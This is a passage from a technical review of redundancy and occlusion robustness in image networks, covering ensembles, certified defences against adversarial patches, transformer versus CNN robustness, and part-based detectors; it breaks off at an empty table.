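where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the networks give to "cow". The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that two answers drawn from these probabilities differ. If both networks say 90%, the penalty is 1.71. If the second says 10%, it is 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some rule is right on both the training data and the shifted data. Their penalty encourages the second network to find another rule that fits the training labels, such as one based on shape if the first uses texture. But the second network can also satisfy the penalty without learning anything new about animals. If all the training images are photographs and all the shifted images are sketches, it can copy the first network on photographs and contradict it on sketches.

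Error correlation is also misleading when two networks disagree completely. With two classes, if the networks disagree on every shifted image, exactly one is right each time, so they never fail together. The same is true of one program that always answers "cow" and another that always answers "camel". Avoiding joint failures is useful only when something else, such as a few labels, identifies the better network. Pagliardini and colleagues propose either selecting a network this way or averaging the networks so that disagreement appears as uncertainty.

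*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reran both methods with their original code and found that their performance depended heavily on the architecture and the form of pretraining. The comparison used DivDis's best head, so choosing the wrong head can't explain that method's variation. A more likely reason is that many rules disagree with the first one, and the network's architecture and pretraining influence which of them it learns. Neither method offers much protection against a shift the designer has no examples of.

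### Several members inside one network

Running several complete networks takes a lot of computation, so engineers have looked for ways to get several predictions from one network. DivDis partly does this, since its heads share all the layers that compute features. If those layers lose the information about the animal's shape, no head can recover it.

A multi-input multi-output network takes several images at once and gives an answer for each. During training the images are different, so a network with three inputs might receive a cat, a lorry and a frog and have to name them in order. The cat's features don't help to name the frog, so training tends to produce a partly separate pathway for each input. After training, the engineer supplies the same image three times and averages the three answers, which takes little more computation than running one ordinary network.

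By design, each pathway has its own weights only in the first layer, where its input enters, and the last layer, which produces its answer. All the pathways have to fit in the layers between, and a small network may not have room to keep them apart. The pathways also learn from the same collection of images, so they can pick up the same shortcut even if their weights barely overlap.

BatchEnsemble shares weights more explicitly. A layer's weights form a table W, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Member i has two short lists of its own numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ, and its weights are

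Wᵢ[a, b] = W[a, b] × rᵢ[a] × sᵢ[b]

Each member can therefore strengthen or weaken whole rows and columns but can't change a single weight independently. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs 1,008,000. This sharing strongly constrains the members. For the four weights where any two rows and two columns meet, the product of one diagonal pair divided by the product of the other is the same for every member, because the members' own scaling factors cancel (as long as none of these weights is zero).

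In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) tested how much ensemble members still differ when they share weights. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on ordinary and heavily corrupted images. The table also includes MC dropout, which runs a single network several times with randomly chosen units switched off. Disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the members' predictions, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

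| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Disagreement, ordinary | Disagreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 55.8% | – | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| MC dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| Separate networks | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.037 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble was no more accurate than a single network, and its members disagreed with each other about one-twentieth as much as separate networks did. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, its members had nearly the same weights and gave almost identical answers, even on unfamiliar images. A second member of this kind therefore adds practically nothing as a backup.

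The accuracy figures are weak evidence on their own, because even separate networks gained less than two points. The near-zero disagreement is stronger evidence. However, Zamyatin and colleagues trained for 75 passes through the data, while the original BatchEnsemble experiments used wider networks and 250 to 375 passes. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of the originally reported gain came from the wider networks, but they did not repeat those experiments. Their result shows that BatchEnsemble can behave as a single model, so a designer should measure disagreement between its members before counting them as separate components.

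### Experts and pruned sub-networks

Many large language models contain routed experts. In some layers, a small router scores a set of sub-networks, the experts, for each piece of input. It sends the input to the one or few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The model doesn't run the other experts on that input, so it can have many more weights than it uses at any one time.

These experts are mostly specialists, not backups. If the router sends an input to an unsuitable expert, a better one elsewhere in the layer can't correct the output. If the router makes a harmful choice on 2% of inputs, increasing the number of experts from 8 to 64 won't reduce that rate unless the router also improves. The experts also depend on shared layers, so damage to the features in an early layer reaches all of them. Even when the router selects two experts, training usually optimizes their combined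 output, so neither has to be useful alone, as in learner collusion.

In *Routing the Lottery*, Stefański, Presta and Byra (2026) prune one network separately for each class or group of data, removing weights that contribute little, so that each specialist sub-network keeps a different selection of the same weights. In a speech experiment, they made one sub-network each for indoor, outdoor and transport noise. The method removed noise better than a single pruned network, but it requires a label for each recording's environment, and a wrong label would activate the wrong sub-network.

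On CIFAR-10, most of the sub-networks kept their accuracy and overlapped little until pruning had removed 70% to 80% of the weights. With further pruning, overlap rose sharply and accuracy collapsed. Stefański and colleagues measure overlap as the number of weights two sub-networks share divided by the number that either uses. If each kept a random quarter of the weights, the overlap would be about 0.14, and if each kept a random tenth, it would be about 0.05. Overlap would therefore fall if the pruning were random, so the observed rise means that the sub-networks were converging on the same weights.

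Overlap rose before or as accuracy fell, so a rise can serve as a warning that needs no labels. It may not cause the drop in accuracy, since both could result from having too few weights left. Overlap also varied with depth, averaging 0.86 in early layers and 0.31 in deep ones. The early layers detect edges and textures that every class needs, so even well-separated specialists depend on largely the same early layers.

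### Duplicate channels as spares

An ordinary network may contain redundancy that nobody designed. Its layers consist of channels, each responding to a learned pattern, and several channels may respond to similar patterns. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) removed individual channels from trained image networks and tested whether others in the same layer could replace them.

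The study sampled 2,720 channels. When removing a channel did noticeable damage, the researchers reconstructed its signal from eight others in the same layer. This helped in 84.3% of cases and reversed a median of 68.7% of the damage. How well the other channels could reconstruct the signal predicted the recovery better than how much information the removed channel carried about the right answer. In early layers the substitute was often a single near-duplicate, while deeper layers tended to need a combination of channels.

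So networks do contain spare information, but they don't necessarily use it when a channel fails. The damage occurred even though all the other channels were still working, and recovery required the researchers to calculate and insert a replacement signal.

Other channels can replace a missing one because their signals are correlated with it on the same images, but this correlation also limits the replacement's value under occlusion. If a van covers a pedestrian's legs, two channels that respond to legs lose their evidence together, and neither can restore the other. Duplicate channels therefore protect much better against damage inside the network, such as a deleted channel or a hardware fault, than against missing evidence in the image. Safaai and colleagues measured replacement on ordinary CIFAR-100 images. A direct test for occlusion would calculate the replacement on clear images and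 then apply it to partly covered ones.

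## How one covered region can mislead the whole network

A single image network also appears redundant, because it computes features at many positions across the image and each position yields its own prediction. If a van hides a pedestrian's legs, the positions around the head should still favour "pedestrian". The van's effect on the network's final answer depends on how many positions its pixels can influence and how the network combines the positions.

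In each layer of a convolutional network, a small filter slides over the previous layer's output and computes each new value from a neighbourhood of typically 3 × 3 values. A value therefore depends on 5 × 5 input pixels after two such layers and 7 × 7 after three, and the area grows faster when the filter moves two steps at a time. The input pixels that can influence a feature are called its receptive field.

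For an image 224 pixels wide, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces a 7 × 7 grid of local features. The network averages these features, and a final layer turns the average into one score per class. The final layer is linear, so applying it to each local feature and then averaging the results gives the same scores. The final scores are therefore the average of 49 sets of local scores, one for each position in the grid. A position's local prediction is the class that scores highest there.

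ResNet-50's 49 local features share their input, although they look like members of an ensemble. Each feature's receptive field is 483 × 483 pixels, more than twice as wide as the image, so every pixel can influence every feature.

### A patch on 3% of the image

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) measured the consequences with adversarial patches. These are small areas, such as printed stickers, whose pixels an attacker chooses to make the network fail. The patches covered 3% of each image, and the test images came from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the share of ResNet-50's predictions that were wrong.

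| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local predictions, clean image | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Local predictions, with patch | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Increase (percentage points) | 24.5 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| Final predictions, with patch | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

Such a small patch can change a quarter or more of the local predictions because their receptive fields share pixels. It leaves some unchanged because a feature depends much more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges.

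Almost every final prediction failed because of both the shared pixels and the averaging of local scores. Shared pixels alone don't explain the failures, because 43.6% of the local predictions on ImageNette were still right with the patch in place, but only 0.9% of the final ones were. Xiang and colleagues found that patches tend to produce extremely large local scores for the wrong class, which can dominate an average. Suppose 48 positions each favour "cow" over "camel" by 5 points, and the one remaining position favours "camel" by 250 points. The average then favours "camel", even though 48 of the 49 local predictions are "cow".

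### Limiting how many features a patch can touch

In a network with small receptive fields, features at different positions share fewer pixels. BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 that replaces many of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which don't enlarge the receptive field. BagNet-17 has a receptive field of 17 × 17 pixels and computes 676 local features (26 × 26) from a 224-pixel image. Neighbouring receptive fields start 8 pixels apart.

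The number of features that a patch can touch follows from counting. Along one side of the image, take a patch p pixels long and receptive fields r pixels long. They overlap if the receptive field starts anywhere between r − 1 pixels before the patch's first pixel and the patch's last pixel, which gives p + r − 1 possible starting points. Receptive fields start only at every s-th pixel, so the patch touches at most

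⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. A square patch on 3% of a 224-pixel image is about 39 pixels wide. For BagNet-17, (39 + 17 − 1)/8 is 6.9, so the patch touches at most 7 positions in each direction, or 49 of the 676 features. For ResNet-50, with receptive fields 32 pixels apart, the formula gives 17 positions in each direction. The grid has only 7, so the patch can touch all 49 features.

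### Combining the local scores safely

Small receptive fields limit how many local scores a patch can change, but not by how much, so the average also has to be replaced. One replacement is clipping, which forces every local score into a fixed range. If scores must lie between −1 and 1, a patch that controls k positions can give a wrong class a lead of at most 2k at those positions. The right class still wins if its total lead at the other positions is more than 2k. With k = 49, a lead of more than 98 points across the other 627 positions is enough.

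PatchGuard deletes suspicious scores instead. It sets negative scores to zero and then does the following for each class:

1. It slides a 7 × 7 window over the grid of local scores and finds the window with the most evidence for that class.
2. It deletes the scores in that window and adds up the rest.

After the window with the most evidence for each class is deleted, the class with the largest remaining total wins. Suppose a patch puts e points of evidence for "camel" into the window it controls, and the rest of the image contains t points. The window deleted for "camel" holds at least e points, so the patch cannot raise the remaining total above t, however large e is.

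The right class can still lose evidence from two windows, because the patch can erase the evidence in one and the algorithm then deletes real evidence in another. PatchGuard therefore certifies an image only if the right class would win after both losses, wherever the patch is. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass such a check. Passing proves that no patch of the given size can make the system give a wrong answer for that image.

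The table shows the results for patches on 3% of the image.

| System | ImageNette: accuracy | ImageNette: certified | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.6% | – | 76.1% | – |
| BagNet-17 | 95.9% | – | 56.5% | – |
| BagNet with clipping | 94.9% | 45.9% | 49.5% | 3.1% |
| BagNet-17 with PatchGuard | 94.8% | 83.0% | 54.1% | 19.7% |

PatchGuard certified far more images than clipping did, partly because its networks were trained for certification and the clipped ones were not. BagNet's local features were also redundant on the easy task, ImageNette. When Xiang and colleagues deleted 8 × 8 windows of BagNet-17's local scores on unattacked images, its accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.7% on average.

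Most of the lost accuracy comes from the small receptive fields, which reduce accuracy on ImageNet by about 20 points. PatchGuard reduces it by only another 2 or so. A 17-pixel square is often enough to tell a church from a parachute, but ImageNet also includes more than a hundred dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart from such a small area.

Larger receptive fields recover some accuracy, but they let one patch affect more of the features. On ImageNette, BagNet with 33-pixel receptive fields had an accuracy of 96.3% with PatchGuard. However, a patch covering 3% of the image can affect about 14% of its features, compared with 7% for BagNet-17, and its certified accuracy was slightly lower at 82.1%. With 9-pixel receptive fields, the patch can affect only about 5% of the features, but the network was less accurate to begin with, and certified accuracy fell to 79.8%.

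### Hiding the patch from an ordinary network

A later defence, *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), avoids this drawback by covering parts of the image instead of deleting local scores. It uses a set of masks, each blanking out one square. The masks overlap so that, wherever a patch of the expected size appears, at least one mask hides it completely. The defence works with any image classifier, including those with large receptive fields.

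PatchCleanser runs the network once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, for each mask whose answer differs from the majority, it runs the network again with every possible second mask added. If the answer stays the same with every second mask, PatchCleanser returns that minority answer. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

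An image is certified if the network classifies the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. The guarantee holds because one mask completely hides whatever patch the attacker adds. Under that mask, the patched image is identical to the clean one, so the network classifies it correctly and still does when a second mask is added. A mask that leaves some of the patch visible may produce a wrong answer, but adding the mask that hides the patch corrects it. A wrong minority answer therefore always fails the second round, and if the majority is wrong, the right answer is in the minority and passes.

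The certificate therefore tests redundancy within the image, because it requires the object to be recognisable with any two of the masked squares missing. For patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer had 83.9% accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy, compared with 54.6% and 26.0% for PatchGuard.

Progress since then has been modest. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in its tests PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, reached 81.4% accuracy and 53.4% certified accuracy for patches of about the same size. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites 64.9% certified accuracy for a version of PatchCleanser with better training and reports 75.5% for its own method.

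The 75.5% figure is doubtful. CertMask uses a single round of masks, exactly six of which hide any given patch. If the predictions under these masks disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the method returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class. Lyu and colleagues prove that enough masks hide the patch, but not that this rule then picks the right label. Suppose there are 100 masks and the right label is "cow". The six masks that hide the patch give "cow", but the attacker's patch produces "camel" under 93 of the other 94 and "cow" under the remaining one. "Cow" then appears seven times, no class appears exactly six times, and the rule returns "camel". A certificate has to rule out such a patch even if it is hard to make.

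### When the evidence is in one place

Masking can't defend against a patch if a single mask hides everything that distinguishes one class from another. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser, a masking defence, on German road signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. Two ordinarily trained networks classified 97.9% and 99.2% of the signs correctly without the defence, but PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of them.

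Speed-limit signs differ from one another only in their digits. For the smaller network, a mask at the border of the image produced an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four masks over the centre produced one between 50% and 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit images passed the test. PatchCleanser's masks also have to be larger than the patch, because just 36 of them must cover every position the patch could take. In this experiment the patch was 5 pixels wide and each mask was 9, so two masks could hide about 16% of the image.

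Training the networks on masked signs raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%, so the signs contained more evidence than the ordinary networks had learned to use. But Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once and tested it on 2,000 images.

### Certifying what the camera sees

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images with known labels. A car receives images that may already contain a patch, so it would be useful to know which of the network's answers to trust. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual masking certificate can't identify those answers. If a patch has fooled the network on an image whose clean version was certified, masking the patch changes the answer, but the certificate requires the masked and unmasked answers to agree.

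MRCert applies up to four masks at once. Its developers tested it with real attacks on ImageNet images. Of the patched images that the undefended network got wrong, MRCert certified 35.1% when the patch was 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when it was 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE certified none at either size.

A system can also raise an alarm instead of trying to recover the right answer. This is easier, and *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a method that could certify almost all the images it classified correctly. But an attacker can trigger the alarm at will, which may be enough to stop a driverless car.

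*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) uses an alarm to protect a system that detects pedestrians and other objects. The system runs an ordinary object detector alongside a second component with small receptive fields and safe aggregation, which estimates only whether something is present at each location. If the second component finds an object that the ordinary detector missed, the system raises an alarm. If the second component misses an object, the system still uses the ordinary detector's output.

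Redundancy is useful here even though the components are unequal. The second component is too inaccurate to replace the ordinary detector, but a patch that makes the detector miss an object won't necessarily make the second component miss it. Combining the two reduced performance on clean images by less than 1%. The guarantee covers only attacks that hide objects, and only for objects that pass the certification test.

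### Missing evidence and false evidence

An adversarial patch is much more harmful than a plain cover of the same size because it can reverse the lead at a position by any amount, instead of just removing it. In the example with 49 positions, a grey square that reduced nine local scores to zero would leave the other 40 favouring "cow" by 5 points each. The average lead would fall from 5 points to about 4, so the answer would still be "cow".

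In Zhou and colleagues' tests, an undefended vision transformer misclassified all 500 ImageNet images when each contained an adversarial patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the image. PatchCURE, which removes the patch's influence by masking, classified 62.2% of the same patched images correctly. So most of these images still had enough evidence outside the patch to classify them, and the undefended transformer failed because of what the patch added.

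Real occluders, such as a parked van, are somewhere in between because they have their own edges, colours and textures. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (King, Aminoff and Leeds, 2026) tested identical stripes over 80 photographs in three colours: black, a colour from the object, and a colour from the scene around it. The stripes hid the same pixels each time, so any difference in accuracy must come from their colour.

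Older CNNs did worst with black stripes and best with stripes in the scene's colour. Most of the transformers did slightly better with black stripes than with scene-coloured ones, as did people, who were right 87.4% of the time with black stripes and 85.5% with scene-coloured ones. The people had an easier task, which was to judge whether two pictures shown in quick succession contained the same kind of object. Tests that use only black or grey covers may therefore give a wrong estimate of how well a network would perform with a real obstacle.

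### How transformers mix regions

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, commonly 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens:

new information for token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information that token j supplies, and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1 for each i. The network calculates the weights from the tokens, so they change with the image, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere.

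In a transformer, any square of the image can influence any other from the first layer on, so by the argument about receptive fields, transformers should be at least as exposed to a bad region as ResNet-50 is. But a transformer can also learn to give blank squares little weight, which matters a great deal when a cover only removes evidence.

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out randomly chosen squares in ImageNet images. With half of the squares gone, the transformer DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly. ResNet-50, a network of about the same size, classified 0.1% correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A larger transformer, DeiT-B, still reached 37% with 90% of the image missing. In its deeper layers, most of the attention was on the visible squares.

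This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of architecture. The black squares lined up with the patches into which the transformers divide an image, so each token was either intact or completely blank, while the CNN's filters ran across hundreds of artificial edges. Transformers also typically train on heavily altered images, which may prepare them for missing regions.

van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, provide a fairer test. They compared a CNN and a transformer from the original CLIP project, which had similar sizes and the same accuracy, 34.8%, on clear pictures of 18 types of vehicle. The researchers covered from 0% to 100% of each picture in grey, in steps of 5%. The table gives the average accuracy over all these steps as a percentage of the accuracy on clear pictures.

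| Type of cover | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Small dots, like snow | 38.2% | 60.0% |
| Thin streaks, like rain | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Random cells of a grid | 48.9% | 64.5% |
| Six vertical bars | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| One edge sliding across the picture | 72.2% | 74.8% |

The transformer was ahead in every test, even with the grid, whose cells did not line up with the square patches the transformer uses. Its lead was 22 points for snow and rain but less than 3 for the sliding edge, which most resembles a vehicle behind a wall.

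Shared causes may explain this pattern. When the sliding edge covers the left third of a picture, both networks can still use the intact features in the other two-thirds. Dots that cover a third of the pixels damage almost every 16-pixel square, so almost no local feature has clean input. The transformer also did worse with dots than with the sliding edge, presumably because it had almost no undamaged tokens to attend to.

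The smaller differences in the table may be noise, because accuracy on clear pictures was low, each type of vehicle had only about 30 test pictures, and van Woerden and colleagues ran each test once. The study also found that training matters, since two larger transformers of nearly equal size, trained with different methods and data, averaged 71.8% and 65.1% on the same measure.

Transformers also did better in the study of coloured stripes, where ViT-B/16 classified 71 of the 80 photographs correctly in every condition, compared with 18 for the CNN ResNet-101. They have no clear advantage against adversarial patches. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), Bai and colleagues found in 2021 that a CNN trained with the transformers' methods resisted patches and other adversarial attacks just as well. This makes sense if attention protects a network by giving blank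 regions little weight, because an attacker can design a patch that receives a lot of weight.

No single architecture is the most robust under every kind of shift. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images with 14 gradually increasing changes in weather and style, including snow that covers more and more of the object. The ranking of the classifiers changed with the type and severity of the shift. The most robust architecture overall was a visual state-space model, which passes information along a sequence of image squares through a running summary, rather than a CNN or a transformer.

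## Detectors that recognise an object from its parts

A general image network may learn to use several parts of an object, but nothing in its design makes it do so. A part-based detector has the parts built in. It has a local detector for each part, such as a wheel or a headlight, and a spatial model of where the parts lie relative to one another. It decides whether there is a car at a given place as follows:

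1. Each local detector scores how well the image matches its part at every nearby position.
2. The spatial model subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance from where the part should be, and the detector keeps the best remaining score for each part.
3. The detector adds up these scores and reports a car if the total passes a threshold.

Suppose a car has six parts that each score 3 points when visible, and the detection threshold is 8 points. If a bush hides three parts and each of them scores −3 because the bush doesn't look like a car part, the total is 0 and the detector misses the car. If the detector instead treats badly matching parts as hidden and scores them 0, the total is 9 and it finds the car.

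Discounting missing parts makes false alarms more likely, because an empty stretch of road no longer loses points for having no wheels. Ghiasi and Fowlkes (2015), in *Occlusion Coherence*, point out that such a detector can't distinguish a picture without a face from a picture of a completely covered face. It therefore still needs a minimum amount of visible evidence.

### One object can hide several parts

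The car detector in the example is a three-out-of-six system. If each part is hidden in 30% of images, independently of the others, fewer than three parts are visible in only 7% of images. But parked vans do not cover parts independently. In every row of the table, each part is hidden in 30% of images, and only the pattern of covering differs. The percentages are the detector's failure rates, assuming that it never misses a visible part.

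| Pattern of covering | One part suffices | Three parts suffice | Four parts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part independently | 0.07% | 7.0% | 25.6% |
| All six parts or none | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The left three (30%), the right three (30%) or none (40%) | 0% | 0% | 60% |

If an occluder hides either everything or nothing, six parts are no better than one. But hiding several parts together isn't always worse than hiding them independently. An occluder that never hides more than three of a car's six parts always leaves enough visible for a detector that needs three, but often leaves too few for one that needs four. A designer therefore needs to know how large the occluders are, as well as how often each part is hidden.

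### Learning which parts disappear together

Ghiasi and Fowlkes built a face detector that takes into account which parts of a face tend to be covered together. A scarf may hide the mouth and chin, but hardly any object hides only alternate points along the jaw. Their model has 68 landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, grouped into ten parts. It allows four patterns of covering per part, typically fully visible, fully covered and two half-covered, and learns which of them occur together in neighbouring parts. Treating each landmark separately would allow 2⁶⁸ patterns across the face.

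Most of the training faces were fully visible, so the researchers generated the occlusion patterns. They picked a random point on the face, divided the image into quadrants at that point, and marked all the landmarks in one quadrant as covered. They didn't have to paint an occluder into the image, because a covered landmark scores 0 whatever hides it.

A comparison model with the same structure treated the covering of each landmark as independent. It located the landmarks about as accurately, but its precision in predicting which ones were covered (the share of its "covered" predictions that were right) was typically 5% lower. So learning coherent patterns of occlusion mainly improved predictions of which landmarks were hidden, which could help a later step such as identifying the person.

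In a test with 766 faces, 430 of them partly covered, the full model also found partly covered faces more reliably than ordinary part models did. There was almost no difference on fully visible faces. But the test didn't include the independent-covering model, so the gain may come simply from allowing for covering. Better predictions of what is hidden also don't change how often an occluder hides too much of the face.

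The generated patterns are guesses about which occluders exist. *Using Segmentation to Predict the Absence of Occluded Parts*, by Ghiasi and Fowlkes, describes a related model that takes the pattern from the image itself by separating the face pixels from the rest.

### Cues that vote for a hidden part

A detector can also infer a hidden part from its neighbours. If a car's headlight is visible, a wheel must be nearby, even if a bush hides it. In *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2017) sorted the internal features of VGG-16, a CNN, into about 200 recurring patterns. For each part, they kept the 45 patterns that best indicated its presence and learned where each one usually lies relative to the part. Each of these patterns found in a test image counts as evidence for the part at the matching position. A missing pattern doesn't count against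 the part, since occlusion may be the cause.

One occluder can hide many of the 45 cues at once, which limits the redundancy they provide. The cues all lie within 120 pixels of the part, in images where the object's shorter side measures 224 pixels.

In *DeepVoting*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues turned the cues and the votes into two layers of a network, so that training could adjust both together. They trained the network only on uncovered vehicles, then tested it on vehicles with two to four unrelated objects pasted over them. They compared it with Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes boxes that might contain an object and then classifies each box's contents. The table gives mean average precision for the vehicles' parts, a score out of 100 that rewards finding parts without raising false alarms.

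| Share of the vehicle covered | Faster R-CNN | Earlier voting method | DeepVoting | DeepVoting trained with surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 53.1 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| 20–40% | 48.3 | 38.0 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| 40–60% | 35.0 | 28.6 | 42.6 | 46.9 |
| 60–80% | 23.0 | 20.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |

DeepVoting matched Faster R-CNN on unoccluded vehicles and beat it on occluded ones, but its score fell by more than half under heavy occlusion. Voting alone gave no advantage, since the earlier voting method did worse than Faster R-CNN at every level of occlusion.

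Zhang and colleagues also investigated why Faster R-CNN failed. When they added the correct boxes to its proposals, its score under the heaviest occlusion rose only from 23.0 to 24.2, so the main problem was the classifier. A box around a hidden wheel mostly contains the object in front of it, while DeepVoting can use evidence from well outside the box.

### A competing model for the occluder

Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied similar ideas to whole objects. Their CompositionalNet keeps the feature layers of an ordinary CNN but replaces its final classifier with a model of which features to expect where. For each class, such as "car", and each position i in the grid of features, the model gives the probability of the feature it finds there:

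p(feature at i | car) = Σₖ αᵢₖ pₖ(feature)

Each k is a recurring pattern, such as the top of a wheel. pₖ is high when the feature closely resembles that pattern, and αᵢₖ is the weight of pattern k at position i in pictures of cars. A wheel pattern therefore has a high weight near the bottom of the image and a low weight near the top.

A second model describes what features look like in pictures that contain none of the objects. It is the same for every position and every class, and it competes with the object model. At each position, the network uses whichever model explains the feature better:

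score(car) = Σᵢ max(object scoreᵢ, occluder scoreᵢ)

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so they are usually negative, and scores closer to zero are better. In this invented example, a tree hides position 3 of a car.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Object model only | With occluder model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −2 | −2 | −20 | −24 | −12 |
| Bus | −6 | −6 | −9 | −21 | −20 |
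| Occluder | −8 | −8 | −8 | | |

Without the occluder model, the answer is "bus", because the tree matches both classes poorly but is slightly closer to a bus than a car. With the model, position 3 adds −8 to the scores of both classes, so the two visible positions determine the answer.

The network makes this choice separately at each position, without the face model's learned patterns. It still outlines occluders quite accurately, because neighbouring features change together when something covers them.

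A longer study by Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested the method on photographs of vehicles with real objects in front of them. The table gives accuracy in percent. ResNeXt is a stronger CNN than VGG-16, and the CompositionalNet here uses ResNeXt's features. The last two columns show the same two systems after training on images with pasted occluders.

| Share covered | Test images | VGG-16 | ResNeXt | CompositionalNet | ResNeXt, pasted occluders | CompositionalNet, pasted occluders |
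|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,036 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 20–40% | 768 | 88.7 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| 40–60% | 306 | 78.8 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| 60–80% | 73 | 63.0 | 73.9 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 91.8 |

When both networks were trained only on uncovered vehicles, the CompositionalNet correctly classified 67 of the 73 most heavily covered ones, and ResNeXt classified 54. But ResNeXt got 65 right after training on images with pasted occluders, so better training examples could give an ordinary network most of the CompositionalNet's advantage.

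The method also did much worse with more classes. On 100 ImageNet classes with 60–80% of the object covered, the better CompositionalNet was right 16.0% of the time, while ResNeXt trained with random squares masked out was right 10.5% of the time. On uncovered images, ResNeXt was more accurate, at 97.1% compared with 94.2%. A few visible parts may be enough to tell a bus from a bicycle but not to choose among 100 classes.

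In the original study, two CompositionalNets that used different layers of the same VGG-16 averaged 92.2% and 93.0% accuracy on artificially covered vehicles, and 95.4% when combined. The one using the earlier layer handled irregular, object-shaped occluders better, while the one using the later layer handled rectangles better. So two classifiers can partly compensate for each other's weaknesses even when they share most of a network.

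These results are from 2020, and general-purpose networks have since become more robust to missing regions. The transformers in Naseer and colleagues' tests performed well when squares of the image were blacked out. Those tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that attention now provides some of the robustness to occlusion that CompositionalNets were designed to add. In *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, King, Leeds and colleagues (2025) consider part models effective but too computationally demanding for real-time detection. Their baseline is a version of YOLO, which finds and classifies objects in a single pass.

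### Parts that a network finds for itself

Recent work on parts often aims instead to explain a network's decisions. A part-prototype network compares regions of an image with typical parts it learned in training, so a user can see which parts it used to recognise an object, such as a car model's grille and square lights. In *Beyond Patches*, Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) compared their network, PCMNet, with two earlier ones, ProtoPNet and PIPNet. The earlier networks use small patches of fixed size, while PCMNet learns larger regions of varying shape.

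To test redundancy, Alehdaghi and colleagues masked a rectangle covering 10%, 20% or 30% of each image, centred on the region that the network being tested responded to most strongly. PCMNet's accuracy declined more gradually than that of the other two networks. The researchers attribute this to redundancy among PCMNet's broader parts.

This test is harder than masking a random region, but it may favour PCMNet. It masked a different region for each network, and a rectangle that completely hides a small patch may leave part of a larger region visible. PCMNet's training also included images with random areas erased.

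In the same study, however, deleting the most important concept from each network's final calculation caused a loss on car models of 59% for PCMNet, 11% for PIPNet and 9% for ProtoPNet. The researchers count a large loss in PCMNet's favour because it shows that the explanation identifies what the decision depended on. For redundancy, though, heavy dependence on one concept is a weakness. The two findings can both be right, because the network recomputes its features after masking and may match other concepts, whereas deleting a concept leaves the others unchanged.

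### When every part fails at once

The part detectors within an object detector all depend on its estimate of where the object is, how large it is and which way it faces, and they usually share the same feature layers.

In *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) extended CompositionalNets to detection and tested the effect of a misplaced bounding box. The table gives their average precision results and one figure from the longer classification study. All the systems were trained on unoccluded vehicles. "Heavy" means that 60–80% of the vehicle is covered, and in the artificial test the occluders also hide 40–60% of its surroundings. The context weight sets how much the surroundings influence detection.

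| Detector | Uncovered | Heavy artificial cover | Heavy real cover |
|---|---|---|---|
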